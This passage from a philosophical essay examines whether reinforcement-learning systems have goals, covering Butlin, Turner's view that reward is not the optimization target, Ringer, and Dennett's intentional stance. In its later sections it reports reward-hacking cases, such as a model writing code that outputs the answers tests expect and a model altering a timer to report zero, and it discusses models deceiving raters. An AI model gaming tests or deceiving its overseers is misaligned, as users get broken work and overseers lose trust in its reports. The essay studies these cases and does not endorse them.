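This is still an etiological explanation. A goal in Butlin's sense is close to a special case of an etiological function, one that a whole system gets by learning from the consequences of its actions in the environment.

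### Which learners qualify

The clearest case is a system that learns a model of its environment and uses it to look ahead. An algorithm called R-Max keeps one table of what each action is likely to lead to and another of the reward to expect in each situation. It works through every sequence of actions up to a fixed length and takes the first step of the best one. A later paper, *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (Butlin, 2023), argues that systems that use a model to look ahead are capable of something we may reasonably call acting for reasons. It claims only minimal agency for reinforcement learners in general.

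Monte Carlo control is at the other extreme. The system plays many episodes with a fixed policy and records how much total reward followed each action in each situation. It then averages the totals, shifts toward the actions with higher averages, and repeats. It doesn't need to record which situation an action led to. Butlin still counts it as an agent, because where an action leads affects the total reward that follows. So a system can be sensitive to instrumental value, in his sense, without representing the consequences of its actions.

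Learning from reward is not always enough to give a system a goal. In a bandit problem, a system has to find out which of several levers gives the most reward, but pulling a lever doesn't change the situation it faces next. Butlin says systems that solve such problems are not generally agents. The toy policy with two levers and a lamp is a bandit solver, so even the view most favorable to inferring goals from reward doesn't imply that it has one.

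He also excludes planners that work from a model a programmer supplied, because they haven't learned anything. His notion of a goal therefore differs from an aim, which is an outcome that a system's present workings track. A route planner with a supplied map will choose another road if the map shows that the usual one is blocked. It passes the test for aiming at the destination, but it isn't an agent on the instrumental view.

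DQN can fail that test even though Butlin counts it as an agent. Engineers often stop training a system and run it with fixed weights, and he holds that it remains an agent because its outputs still come from the right kind of learning. If engineers freeze DQN and then change the game so that climbing the ladder loses points, while everything on the screen looks the same, DQN will keep climbing, so it doesn't aim at the score. If only the ladder's position changes, DQN may well walk to the new place, so it might aim at reaching ladders.

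Butlin considers defining action by its immediate causes instead, such as reasoning at the time. He objects that this definition would struggle to separate AlexNet from DQN, since neither does much reasoning before it responds. *Agency as a functional kind* (February 2026) nevertheless defines agency by a present ability, the ability to make counterfactual models of the outcomes of one's actions. R-Max easily meets this definition, but DQN is a doubtful case because it estimates how much reward will follow an action without modeling what will happen. Butlin's objection should therefore worry only people who are already confident that DQN is an agent.

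### The same behavior with a different history

A policy is only a mapping from situations to actions, so someone could record what a trained DQN does in each situation and use supervised learning to train a second network to do the same. If the training worked perfectly, the two networks would play the game identically. Butlin says that only the original DQN is an agent.

His reason is that the copy learned by comparing its outputs with recorded answers, not from the consequences of those outputs. Instrumental value helps explain where the answers came from, but the copy's learning process did not respond to it.

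The verdict is easier to understand as a claim about standards of success. Suppose both networks make the same move and lose the game. DQN has failed, because its learning promoted high scores and the move led to a low one, but the copy has succeeded, because its learning promoted agreement with DQN. This difference is real, but it doesn't help predict what either network will do next.

In practice, a copy is rarely perfect, and knowing how it was trained helps predict how its behavior will differ from DQN's. If the copy learned only from games that DQN played well, one mistake can put it in a position those games never covered. DQN probably reached similar positions during its own training and learned something about recovering from them, so we would expect the copy to recover less well. But this is a prediction about differences in behavior, and the two networks could have behaved the same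 despite their different training.

Copying weights raises a related problem, because Butlin's claims are about particular running systems, not algorithms. When a company copies DQN's weights to a new machine, the system running there has never played a training game. Butlin presumably has to say that the new system inherits the weights' training history. That is plausible, but the supervised copy's behavior also traces back to DQN's training, though less directly. He can reply that the supervised copy came from a new learning process that was insensitive to consequences, but it is hard to see why this should matter so much when the result is the same.

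Swampman, a duplicate of a living person created by chance when lightning strikes, has no history of learning. Butlin accepts that Swampman would not be an agent at first. On his view, Swampman could walk to a kitchen, find it empty and go out to buy food, and none of this would count as action. Philosophers who tie mental content to history already accept similar conclusions, so this example won't change their minds. But anyone who wants to predict what Swampman will do when the shop is closed needs to know how he works now.

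Ordinary animals might be a better test. Butlin says it would support his account if most animals turned out to be agents and most plants, populations and organs did not, but he doesn't make the comparison. A newly hatched sea turtle that crawls to the water has had no chance to learn that crawling there is beneficial. On the instrumental view, its crawl is apparently not an action, though many people would call it one.

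### Language models before and after reinforcement learning

Butlin holds that language models that have only been pre-trained are not agents. During pre-training, the next word of the text is the same whatever the model predicts, so the model can't learn to exploit the effects of its outputs. When people later use the model to write long passages, each word it produces becomes part of its input. Planning ahead would then be useful, but nothing in the training rewarded it.

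Looking ahead isn't enough to make a system an agent, according to Butlin. Some translation programs use beam search, which compares several possible sentences before producing one. Butlin doesn't count this as agency, because the output is the whole sentence and the program doesn't choose it for its effect on later inputs. He also describes how a language model could contribute to agency. A chatbot would be acting instrumentally if it could predict how a user would respond, evaluate the conversations that might follow and choose its words accordingly.

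His 2022 article mentions InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that developers fine-tuned by reinforcement learning on human judgments, without saying outright whether it is an agent. A paper he published in 2024 goes further, according to *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, a set of teaching slides that compares it with work by Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini. In that paper he asks whether sensitivity to instrumental value can explain a system's outputs, and he lets a system qualify by learning from its prompt or its stored memories as well as through changes to its weights. The slides give these verdicts:

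| System | Is it an agent? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot without fine-tuning | Borderline | It depends on how systematically the model learns from what is in its prompt |
| Chatbot fine-tuned on human ratings | Yes, with a reservation | Each word can serve the rest of the answer, but training treats each prompt separately |
| Simulated characters with memories and written goals | Yes | They can learn from experience which outputs serve their goals |
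| Reflexion, which evaluates its own attempts | Clearly yes | Its builders designed it to find and use information about what works |

The reservation about fine-tuned chatbots matters because whether their training meets the instrumental view's requirement depends on what we count as an action. If we treat a whole answer as one action, fine-tuning on separate prompts resembles a bandit problem, since the answer has no effect on the next prompt. If we treat each word as an action, the same training run meets the requirement, since every word changes the input for the next one and the reward comes at the end.

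Khetarpal, Lyle and colleagues (2025) argue that agency can only be measured relative to a reference frame, and this looks like an example. Butlin could answer that the model does produce its words one at a time. But the goal that follows is narrow. It could explain why the model opens an answer in a way that makes a good ending easier, but it gives no reason to expect the model to hold something back so that the user returns with another question.

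Longer training makes the case stronger. Developers now use reinforcement learning on tasks in which a model writes a program, runs it, reads the error message and tries again. The reward depends on whether the finished program passes its tests. Developers also reward models for correct answers after long written reasoning. Sripada, in *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, calls reinforcement learning algorithms the basis for agency in artificial systems. His slides show a puzzle about how many sisters Julia's brother has, and the solution starts by working out how many girls there are. If only the final answer is rewarded, that first step earns no reward itself but makes a correct answer more likely.

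The training rules for such tasks often resemble Monte Carlo control more than DQN's step-by-step updates. In the simplest version, the training program multiplies the weight change for every word in an attempt by the same final reward. A useless remark in a successful attempt therefore gets as much credit as the step that solved the problem. But useful steps appear more often in successful attempts, so over many attempts training favors them. Since Butlin accepts Monte Carlo control, he should accept this kind of training too, and models trained this way are probably agents on his account.

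Even so, not everything such a model writes is an action. For Butlin, whether an output is an action depends on what explains it, and pre-training may explain much of a model's vocabulary and factual knowledge. One reply could mix words the model learned to produce because they were useful with words it would have produced anyway. To separate them, researchers would have to compare the model before and after reinforcement learning. Even then, they would miss habits that pre-training created and reward helped to maintain.

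Developers also often make supervised copies by training a small model to reproduce the outputs of a larger one, a practice called distillation. If the large model learned from reward and the small one only imitated it, the small one is not an agent on the instrumental view, even if it writes and repairs programs just as well. But that distinction is irrelevant to deciding which of the two needs closer supervision.

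*Think carefully before calling RL policies “agents”* argues against calling every system trained by reinforcement learning an agent, because the word assumes something that people ought to investigate. The post recommends the neutral term “policy”. Butlin argues for the word “agent” instead of taking it for granted, but readers can easily take it to mean more than he intends, especially when the system is a chatbot that talks about its plans.

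### Goals that nothing need have in mind

An animal acting purely from habit can have a goal in Butlin's sense, provided that it acquired the habit through the right kind of learning. Butlin states that he is not describing what it is for a person to have a goal in mind, or the difference between goal-directed and habitual behavior, which psychologists test by changing what an action leads to or how much the animal wants that outcome.

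Having a goal in this sense also takes less than having a desire. *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?* describes the philosopher Warren Quinn's example of a man in a state that makes him turn on every radio he can, though he sees nothing good about doing so. The state is unconnected to his other concerns and seems to give him no reason to turn on radios. According to the slides, the 2024 paper concludes that a desire must play a part in practical reasoning and come from processes that tend to make a system's desires coherent. Shea's *Representation and Agency* likewise treats mechanisms that keep representations coherent as characteristic of agents.

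The simulated characters in the table show how much these notions can differ. They come from a 2023 experiment with 25 characters in a virtual town, in which a program repeatedly prompted a language model to choose each character's next action. One character had the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party, and it invited others and organized the event. The designers wrote that goal into every prompt, and the character could not revise it, so the 2024 paper doesn't count it as a desire. It was also not the goal of the language model's training, so nobody could have predicted the party from knowing how developers had rewarded the model.

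It is also unclear what goal reinforcement learning is supposed to supply. The 2022 article describes it as greater reward over an episode. That fits the field's usual definition, quoted by Haas from Sutton and Barto's textbook, that an agent's goals amount to maximizing the total reward it can expect. But the abstract of *Desire in AI*, a forthcoming chapter by Butlin on PhilPeople, gives "winning games or helping users" as examples of goals that AI systems arguably pursue. Winning and getting high reward may always go together during training, and the instrumental view doesn't determine which the system would pursue if winning no longer brought high reward.

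If we know that a system learned from reward over whole episodes, then on the instrumental view, we can say that many of its actions exist because they contributed to reward, and that an action that lowers its reward is a failure by the standard of its training. We can also expect it to take unrewarded steps toward later reward in situations like those it trained on. We can't infer that it represents reward, would look for a new route to reward if the old one stopped working, or is pursuing anything beyond the end of an episode. DQN, for example, has a goal in Butlin's sense even while it climbs a ladder that now lowers its score.

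## Third view: aims depend on how the system works now

On the third view, selection and learning explain why a mechanism exists, but what the system aims at depends on what that mechanism responds to now. If DQN keeps climbing a ladder after climbing has started to lose points, it does not aim at points, whatever its learning promoted. A perfect copy of DQN that learned by imitation would, on this view, have the same aims as DQN, because the two respond in the same way to every situation in the game.

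### Adaptation-executers

The view's slogan comes from evolutionary psychology. In *The Psychological Foundations of Culture*, Tooby and Cosmides (1995) called organisms "adaptation-executers", whereas some researchers had described individual people and animals as striving to maximize their fitness, which is roughly their success at leaving descendants. Natural selection leaves an animal with mechanisms that worked well enough for its ancestors, but it can't adjust them to that animal's situation, so they operate even when they no longer help. A hedgehog rolls into a ball when threatened, which protects it from many predators but not from cars. It could run, but nothing in it tracks whether rolling up will save it this time.

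The LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors* uses taste as an example. If our taste buds aimed at fitness, someone who had eaten too many calories and too few micronutrients would start to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers disgusting. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, used the same example in a 2007 essay. He argued that human taste suits a world of near-starvation, apples and roast rabbit, but now operates in a world of cheap chocolate and constant advertising.

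Executing instructions or adaptations can include pursuing something, though the slogan can suggest otherwise. Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, only executed instructions, and by executing them it searched for strong moves. Similarly, a hungry person who finds one shop closed will walk to another. The comparison with organisms therefore leaves open whether trained systems have aims, but it shows that any aims they have may differ from whatever selection favored.

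### Turner's argument about reward

Alex Turner says that when he wrote his doctoral thesis on the theory of reinforcement learning, he believed trained systems try to maximize reward. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), he argues that this belief was mistaken.

He defines a reward optimizer as a system that reliably chooses reward over completing the task when it can't have both. Suppose a robot puts trash in a can, and a person then presses a button that gives the robot reward. A reward optimizer will leave the trash on the floor and press the button itself. If the button stops working, it will also leave the trash. Because the definition concerns the system's choices, it can apply to a system that doesn't explicitly represent reward.

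Turner explains his view of learning with a trip to a pizza shop. Before the first bite, a person has thoughts such as "It'll be fun to hang out with my friends" and "The pizza shop is nearby". The taste then triggers reward in the brain, and learning makes the thoughts and decisions that led to the reward more likely in similar situations. Those thoughts were about friends, shops and pizza, not reward. If the person had instead been thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be, learning might strengthen that thought, and the person could gradually come to seek reward for its own sake. Turner accepts that this can happen but doesn't think it has to.

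For a trained policy, the argument goes like this:

1. Reward enters training as a number that scales the change to the weights.
2. The change makes certain actions more likely in certain situations.
3. A policy can produce those actions without representing reward or comparing actions by how much reward they bring.
4. So training on reward does not, by itself, make reward the policy's target.

The toy lever policy shows that the third step is possible, since it learned to favor the right lever using two weights that have nothing to do with reward.

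The essay originally said that reward reinforces the computations that came before it. Turner withdrew this as a general claim in November 2022, and the lever policy shows why he was right. Both of its weights started at zero, so its first press was random, and the update created a tendency instead of reinforcing an existing one.

Turner suggests replacing "reward" with "cognition-updater", because "reward" makes people think of pleasure. Suppose the trash robot works out what its button does and considers pressing it. Pressing it would change the robot so that it pressed the button more often in future. If training has only built dispositions about trash, nothing in the robot favors that result. A robot that planned ahead and aimed at clean floors would even have a reason to avoid the button, since pressing it could train the robot to stop cleaning.

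Turner rejects the common reply that, because training selects for high reward, it must produce systems that seek high reward. He argues that evolution selected for fitness and did not produce organisms that seek fitness. One counterexample is enough to make the inference invalid, though Turner acknowledges that the conclusion could still be true of AI for some other reason.

Mathematicians have also proved that some learning algorithms eventually find the policy that earns the most reward. If those proofs applied to the trash robot, it would eventually learn to press the button. But the proofs assume that the system tries every action, and Turner points out that a real robot that did this would soon destroy itself.

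A small calculation shows how much this assumption matters. Suppose the robot has two options, each with its own score in the policy. Putting trash away earns a reward of 1 and pressing the button earns 100. The robot starts with a one-in-a-million chance of pressing, and the step size is 0.01. On average, it makes a million choices before its first press. That press multiplies the odds of pressing by about seven, so the next takes about 135,000 choices and the one after that about 18,000. Soon the robot presses the button nearly every time. The proofs are right about what happens eventually, but if training stopped after 100,000 choices, the robot would have about a 90 percent chance of never having pressed the button.

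Even a robot that had learned to press the button would not necessarily aim at reward. If engineers froze its weights, disconnected the button and attached the reward to a switch across the room, the robot would keep pressing the button. It would have learned a new habit, which would be dangerous if the button mattered, without learning to seek reward.

In September 2023, Turner added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods. "Model-free" means the system doesn't plan using a learned model of its environment. These methods include REINFORCE, the basic rule behind the lever example, and PPO, a popular method that limits how much each update can change the policy.

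Turner also argues against reading a reward function as a list of what its designers value. A utility function ranks outcomes by how good they are, but designers often choose rewards for their effect on learning. In a game with a prize at the top of a ladder, they might give points for walking toward the ladder only because the system would otherwise take too long to find the prize. Researchers call this practice reward shaping.

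Humans are an awkward case for Turner's prediction that reward will not become a system's main target. He thinks most people, unless very hungry, would rather have the pleasure of eating pizza without the pizza than the pizza without the pleasure. If pleasure is the brain's reward signal, many people come close to meeting his definition of a reward optimizer in this case. Turner says he doesn't know how pleasure and reward are related, and he expects intelligent systems that learn from reward to care about it somewhat, but not primarily.

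### Models do not receive reward

In the basic setup for reinforcement learning, the score goes to the program that updates the model's weights, and the model never receives it. Ringer (2022), in *Models Don't "Get Reward"*, argues that it is therefore wrong to picture reinforcement learning as training a dog to sit by giving it biscuits, where the dog likes biscuits and learns that sitting gets it more of them.

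Ringer asks readers to imagine that the model is conscious. It would wake up with no memories, act for a while, fall unconscious and wake up again with slightly different inclinations. He compares this to breeding from the dogs that happen to sit and killing the rest. This would eventually produce dogs that sit on command, even though none had ever received a biscuit.

Surgery on one dog's brain would be a closer comparison than breeding, because gradient descent changes a single network. But surgery would not require giving the dog a biscuit either, so Ringer's main point still holds. An ordinary dog can taste a biscuit, remember it and come to expect another, whereas a policy in the basic setup has no input that would let it detect its reward.

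Ringer uses this point to correct a common warning about models that learn from human ratings. According to the warning, people can be fooled into giving reward, so models will fool them in order to get more of it. He thinks this runs together two dangers:

- Raters may approve of misleading answers because they don't know any better, and training will then make such answers more common. This can happen even if the model has no goals.
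- Training may produce a model with an internal goal that correlates closely with the raters' approval, and the model may deceive people in pursuit of that goal.

Better-informed raters would directly reduce the first danger. To judge how serious the second is, we would need to know what kind of mechanism training had produced. Ringer says he used to think models were certain to behave well in training just to score highly. He now thinks this could happen only if training first made a model goal-directed.

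He goes too far when he says that, because the model doesn't see the reward, it should be obvious that it won't learn the goal of getting more reward. People can aim at things they will never see, such as a good reputation after their death. A language model trained on text about reinforcement learning could likewise have an aim that refers to reward.

Some designs do give the model information about reward. A decision transformer takes a desired total reward as an input and produces actions to match. Many other methods train a component called a critic to predict future reward. The critic often shares weights with the policy, and those weights may carry information about how much reward to expect. That information alone does not give the policy the aim of getting reward.

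### Selective and predictive optimization

A hacker and a strain of bacteria may both get past the defenses against them. The hacker predicts what will work, while the bacteria survive antibiotics because the drugs have killed the ones that aren't resistant. The essay *Optimisation* generalizes this distinction. Something may be very good at achieving an outcome because predictions about how to achieve it guide its behavior, or because selection favored behavior that achieves it. The essay's computing examples are a program that searches through possible moves in Connect Four and a network trained by gradient descent on Atari games. Whether gradient descent is really selection is disputed, but the distinction only requires that the network's behavior reflect what worked in training.

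Someone who mistakes selected behavior for predictive behavior will overestimate how well it carries over to new conditions and may see intentions that aren't there. According to the essay, observers can also underestimate selected behavior. A policy may do very little computation before it acts and still perform extremely well, because most of the search took place during training.

Many systems are mixtures. AlphaZero, which plays chess and Go, looks ahead to find good moves and trains its network to suggest them. If we ran the network without the search, it would often play the move the search had found, but without looking ahead itself.

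The essay counts behavior as guided by prediction even if only the system's maker did the predicting. That is too broad for deciding what a system aims at. A printed sheet of driving directions comes from someone who planned a route, but it does not change when a road closes. On the third view, prediction supports attributing an aim to a system only if it affects what the system does as circumstances change.

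### Systems that search for reward

Some systems do choose actions by predicting reward. A simple example is R-Max, which looks ahead using a table of expected rewards. If an engineer changes the table so that a different lever has the highest expected reward, R-Max will choose that lever the next time it acts, without further training.

AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, looks ahead by simulating games. In each simulated position *s*, it chooses the move *a* that maximizes

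Q(s, a) + u(s, a)

Q(s, a) is the average predicted result of the simulations that passed through move a in position s, and u(s, a) is a bonus that encourages exploration. A win counts as +1 and a loss as −1, which are also the game's rewards. AlphaGo therefore clearly uses predicted reward to choose its moves.

Language models can also be part of such a system. In best-of-n sampling, a model writes several answers, a second network scores them, and a program returns the answer with the highest score. If engineers replaced the second network with one that gave short answers higher scores, the program would immediately return shorter answers, even though the language model had not changed. The system as a whole tracks the score, whether or not the language model does.

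Defenders of the third view can accept all of this, because in each case they can point to the mechanism that compares options by predicted reward. But a system that compares options this way may not track actual reward. If the reward moves and nobody updates R-Max's table, R-Max will still go to the old location, so it tracks actual reward only as long as it keeps learning.

Turner accepts that AIXI would seek reward. AIXI is an idealized mathematical agent that considers every environment a computer could simulate and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. He thinks it has little practical relevance, because he knows of no real training method whose results approach it. He suspects that the most important factor is how much of a system's computation is search when it acts.

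A more serious objection is that model-free training methods, which his essay does cover, can produce a policy that tracks reward. The frozen lever policy kept pressing the right lever after the reward moved to the left one. Suppose engineers use the same update rule to train a network that can carry information from one step to the next. They feed it a record of its past rewards and often change which lever gives the reward during training. Even with its weights frozen, such a network can switch levers when its usual one stops giving rewards. Research on meta-learning, in which systems learn how to learn, has produced many networks like this.

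Suppose the better lever gives a reward 80 percent of the time and the other gives one 20 percent of the time. An ideal reasoner pressing the better lever starts with a 1 percent belief that the levers have swapped. A failure is four times as likely if they have, so each one multiplies the odds of a swap by four. After three failures the odds are 64 to 99, and after four they are 256 to 99. If we ignore the chance of another swap during these presses, the reasoner should change levers after the fourth failure. A network could learn to do nearly the same thing without anyone programming it to calculate probabilities.

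This network passes the test for aiming at reward, at least with the levers, because it switches when a different press would bring the reward. The restriction to policy-gradient methods therefore doesn't guarantee that a policy won't aim at reward. But the example supports the third view's main claim. Engineers trained both lever policies with the same rule to earn the same reward, yet the policies track different things because only one can use its past rewards.

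Other critics think training will often favor mechanisms that track reward. In the discussion of Turner's essay, Paul Christiano argued that a system that understands the world well will tend to get more reward by choosing actions for their expected reward than by trying to complete the task. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* treats reward-seeking as one case of a wider tendency to pursue whatever leads to being selected. These are claims about which mechanisms training produces, so someone can accept them and still think the mechanism determines the aim.

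### Reward as a measure of success

Turner's argument may leave out the measure of value that learning needs. One reply to it distinguishes target states, the states of the world an agent pursues, from success metrics, which measure how valuable a state is. For someone who wants ice cream, eating it is a target state, and the success metric is the value that the brain's reward signals convey. On this view, Turner is right that agents typically don't pursue reward as a target state, but they acquire their target states by optimizing for reward as a success metric, so reward is an optimization target in that sense.

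The main argument for this view concerns systems that keep learning while they act. Such a system has to choose between an option it knows and one that might be better. Suppose a familiar flavor of ice cream is worth 7, while a new one is equally likely to be worth 10 or 2. The new flavor's average value is only 6, so a person who will visit the shop once should choose the familiar one. But someone who will visit ten times should try the new flavor first. Always choosing the familiar one gives a total of 70, while trying the new one and then sticking with whichever is better gives an average total of 6 + 9 × 8.5, or 82.5. To make this comparison, the person needs a common scale for weighing what they might learn against what they would give up.

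Many neuroscientists think the brain has such a scale, a "common currency" of value that it uses to compare quite different goods, though others dispute this. If the brain does have one, reward in animals does more than strengthen whatever came before it.

The argument is convincing for a system that does this sort of calculation, and the third view can count that system as aiming at high total value. But simpler learners don't compare what they might learn by exploring with what they would lose. DQN, for example, explores by occasionally taking a random action, without calculating what it might learn. Its update rule uses reward to improve its estimates, but once engineers freeze its weights, reward no longer changes those estimates.

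The distinction is still useful, because a utility function in economics often plays both roles, which makes the difference easy to miss. It also improves the comparison with evolution. Natural selection's success metric was reproductive fitness. It produced brains with a different success metric, based on signals such as pleasure and hunger, and those brains learned to pursue particular things such as ice cream. The claim that people don't pursue fitness therefore doesn't settle how closely they pursue their own brain's reward, which is the better comparison for a system trained by reinforcement learning.

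### What Turner kept and what he withdrew

In a later essay, Turner responded to people who often asked him whether the behavior of language models had proved him wrong. Models frequently engaged in "reward hacking". For example, a model asked to write a program might write code that just outputs the answers the tests expect. Turner replied that the term covers two things. Writing code to fool the tests is specification gaming, because the model has found an unintended way to score highly. Reward optimization would mean trying to increase the reward number for its own sake, perhaps by overwriting the program that calculates it. He thinks nearly all the observed cases are specification gaming, which his original essay was not about.

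He then separated three claims:

- Reward is not by definition what a trained system aims at.
- In realistic settings, reward functions do not represent goals.
- Systems trained by reinforcement learning will not primarily try to optimize their reward signal.

Turner stands by the first two claims, which are conceptual, and says they would still be true even if someone trained a reward optimizer. He also still believes the third, citing an experiment in which a model almost never tampered with its reward. But he treats that claim as a prediction and has published criteria for deciding whether it has failed.

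He did withdraw one of his original arguments for that prediction. He had reasoned that reward could become a system's main goal only if the system started seeking it early in training, before it knew what reward was. This may be true of people, who come to care about their friends long before they learn how the brain's reward system works. But language models learn about reward from their pre-training text. When reinforcement learning begins, a model may already be able to reason about what will earn reward, and training can strengthen that reasoning if it leads to high scores.

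Turner therefore considers reward optimization more likely than he did in 2022. Another of his reasons is that pre-training text contains many stories in which clever AI systems seek reward, and a model that regards itself as a clever AI system may imitate them. A third is that it would probably be easy to deliberately make a model prioritize reward, since one could start by telling it to. These reasons weaken the case for expecting some other target, though they don't make reward the target by definition.

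Some of Turner's readers accept his distinction but doubt that it matters much in practice. They suggest that some models want to "solve the task" in a sense closer to earning reward than to doing what the user intended, so tampering with the tests counts as solving it. In one case they discuss, a model that was supposed to speed up a function instead altered the timer to report zero. This was reward tampering if the timer is part of the reward function, and specification gaming if the timer only supplies a measurement to it, but the user has a slow function either way. The difference matters more for predicting what the model will do elsewhere, because a model that only wants the timer to show a low number has no reason to interfere with a reward that doesn't depend on the timer.

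Even a model's written reasoning may not settle what it aims at. Turner lists four possible explanations for a model writing that it should do something "to get higher reward". The model may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, or repeating how AI systems talk in the text it learned from. It may also want reward, either as a means to something else or for its own sake. He adds that researchers don't yet have a reliable way to tell why a model chose an action, because different motives can produce the same behavior.

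## Fourth view: an aim is whatever description predicts best

If two motives would lead a model to act the same way in every possible situation, it is unclear what would make it true that the model has one rather than the other. The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought nothing would, because on his view a system has an aim if we can reliably predict its behavior by treating it as having that aim, and there is no deeper fact behind the successful predictions.

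### Three ways to predict one network

Dennett distinguished three strategies, which he called stances, for predicting what a thing will do. In the physical stance, we use the thing's physical makeup and the laws of physics. In the design stance, we ignore those details and expect the thing to do what someone made it, or natural selection shaped it, to do. In the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe and want, then expect it to do whatever would get it what it wants if its beliefs were true.

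All three stances apply to AlphaGo's policy network, the part of the program that suggests moves. From the physical stance, we would predict its moves by following the currents through the processors, which would take far more work than running the network. From the design stance, we know engineers trained it to play like experts and to win, so we expect strong moves in ordinary positions and weaker ones in positions that rarely came up. From the intentional stance, we assume it wants to win and has noticed a threat to its stones in the corner, so we expect it to defend them or give them up for a larger gain elsewhere.

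*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) points out that the intentional stance suits the Go network even though the network doesn't look ahead. A mechanical description would be mostly a long list of apparently arbitrary weights, whereas "it wants to win at the game of go" is very short. A mechanical description works better for a falling stone, because Newton's laws already explain why it follows a parabola, and saying that it wants to reach the ground does not. For a thermostat, "start heating below 20 degrees" and "keep the room near 20 degrees" are about equally simple.

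A training record directly supports only the design stance. We know from the record which behavior training strengthened, so we can expect more of it in similar conditions. On Dennett's view, whether the system also has an aim depends on whether we would predict it better by attributing beliefs and wants to it.

### The vending machine in Panama

Dennett's argument that there are no deeper facts about purpose starts with a coin detector. An American drinks machine enters a certain state when someone inserts a US quarter, and then accepts the coin. It enters the same state for a metal slug of the right size and weight. We call this a mistake only because the machine's makers and owners wanted it to detect quarters.

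Someone then ships the machine to Panama, where the quarter-balboas minted between 1966 and 1984 have the same weight, size and metal as US quarters. The machine accepts them. If a local drinks company selected the machine because it could do this, then according to Dennett its first acceptance of a quarter-balboa is correct, and accepting a US quarter is now a mistake. If the machine arrived by accident, the state means nothing until someone puts the machine to use, even though the machine is internally the same in both cases.

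Many philosophers accept this about machines, whose purposes come from people, but think that human thoughts have meanings of their own. Dennett replied by imagining someone who wants to sleep until the year 2401 and builds a robot to carry and protect the sleeping capsule. The robot has to find energy, avoid danger and bargain with other robots, and it may take up projects its builder would have hated. Dennett argued that if the robot's purposes still come only from its builder, then ours come only from natural selection, because our bodies protect our genes much as the robot protects the sleeper. Natural selection left no record of what anything was for, so when two accounts of a trait's function fit equally well, no further fact makes one of them right.

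Dretske hoped that a history of learning could determine what a state means. Jerry Fodor objected that this requires a sharp line between learning and what comes after. Trained networks often have such a line, because engineers freeze their weights. But freezing the weights only sets when the history ends. If two outcomes always occurred together before then, freezing doesn't determine which of them a state was for.

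Dennett's conclusion is more convincing for functions than for aims. Moving the machine to Panama changes which acceptances count as mistakes, but not which coins it will accept. The move does change what we should expect of the owner, who will now repair the machine if it starts rejecting balboas. By contrast, whether the robot aims to protect the sleeper or itself affects what it would do if it could save only one of them. Dennett could agree, since someone using the intentional stance would have to predict that choice correctly.

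### Treating organisms or selection as agents

Dennett often wrote about what "Mother Nature" had in mind, as though natural selection were an agent too. The philosopher of biology Samir Okasha distinguishes treating an organism as an agent whose goal is to survive or reproduce from treating natural selection as an agent that chooses traits for their effect on fitness. He thinks the first can be justified if the organism's traits work together toward one overall goal, but he is much more doubtful about the second.

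Being selected for an outcome is easy to confuse with aiming at it. In one of Dennett's examples, a newly hatched cuckoo rolls the other eggs out of the nest. We can say that natural selection favored this behavior because it removes competitors for food, but the chick need not have that goal.

In machine learning, "the model wants reward" treats the trained network as the agent, and "gradient descent wants low loss" treats the training process as one. Treating training as an agent is easier to defend than treating Mother Nature as one. A passage quoted in the post *discovering agents* describes a heater that someone has altered to cool the room. The existing thermostat won't adapt, so it isn't an agent by the passage's definition. But if the designers had known about the change, they would probably have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with its creation process is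 an agent. The passage also counts reinforcement learning as an agent, because retraining in a different environment would produce a different policy. Calling the training process an agent leaves open what the finished policy aims at.

Biologists who study behavior commonly treat organisms as agents that try to maximize their fitness. Alan Grafen has tried to justify this mathematically, in a program that Birch, in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, examines in detail. Grafen starts from a simplified form of the Price equation, which describes how selection changes a population:

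Δp̄ = Cov(w, p) / w̄

Here *w* is an individual's number of offspring and w̄ is the average number. The score *p* is anything that offspring inherit by averaging their parents' contributions, such as how much of a certain gene an individual carries. The covariance, Cov(w, p), is positive if individuals with high scores tend to have more offspring. For example, a population might have four organisms that reproduce by copying themselves. Two carry a gene and have three offspring each, and the other two lack it and have one each. The covariance is 0.5 and the average number of offspring is 2, so the gene's frequency rises by 0.5/2 = 0.25, from one half to three quarters.

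Grafen combines this with a method that economists use to model rational choice. He specifies a set of available traits and calls an organism optimal if no trait in the set would give it higher expected fitness. He then proves four links:

- If every organism is optimal, there are no fitness differences for selection to act on, and no available trait would be favored if it appeared.
- If all organisms are equally far from optimal, there are still no fitness differences, but some available trait would be favored.
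- If organisms differ in fitness, each gene's frequency changes according to its covariance with fitness.
- If there are no fitness differences and no available trait would be favored, every organism is optimal.

The proofs assume no mutation, fair inheritance, and that all organisms face the same options with the same payoffs. Grafen's first version also excluded social interaction. A later version allows it by using inclusive fitness, which accounts for an organism's effects on its relatives' reproduction.

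Birch accepts the proofs but denies they show that populations settle where organisms maximize fitness. People with one copy of the sickle-cell gene resist malaria, while those with two copies develop anemia. Where malaria is common, selection keeps both versions of the gene in the population, so the population is stable although many people lack the best available trait. If everyone had one copy of each version, everyone would be optimal, but random mating would give about half of the next generation two copies of the same version. The proofs also don't show that selection moves populations toward an optimum, because traits can replace one another in a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, without bringing the organisms any closer to one.

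Selection can even make a population worse off on average. *Adaptation, Local Frequency-Dependent and Global Frequency-Independent Selection* (Bourrat, 2020) illustrates this with a game between "hawks", which fight over food, and "doves", which share it or fly away. Suppose the food is worth 2 points and a fight takes away 4. Two doves get 1 each, a hawk that meets a dove gets 2, and two hawks lose 1 each. If a few hawks appear among doves, selection leads to an even mix in which the average payoff is 0.5, half of what the doves had. Each animal is still doing as well as it can, given what the others do. Similarly, the best move for a policy that trains against copies of itself depends on how the copies play.

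According to Bourrat, Okasha also thinks Grafen's program explains only a limited amount, partly because it doesn't cover cases where fitness depends on how common a trait is. Bourrat himself argues that the link between selection and adaptation returns if we consider many populations over a long time. Birch suggests looking for the conditions under which selection produces fitness-maximizing traits, then checking whether those conditions held in a given case.

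Even if Grafen's project succeeded completely, it would not show that organisms track their fitness. A plant with one fixed response could be optimal if no available trait did better in the conditions where it evolved. We could then predict the plant's behavior well in those conditions by treating it as an agent that maximizes fitness, but those predictions might fail in other conditions.

### Comparing agents with devices

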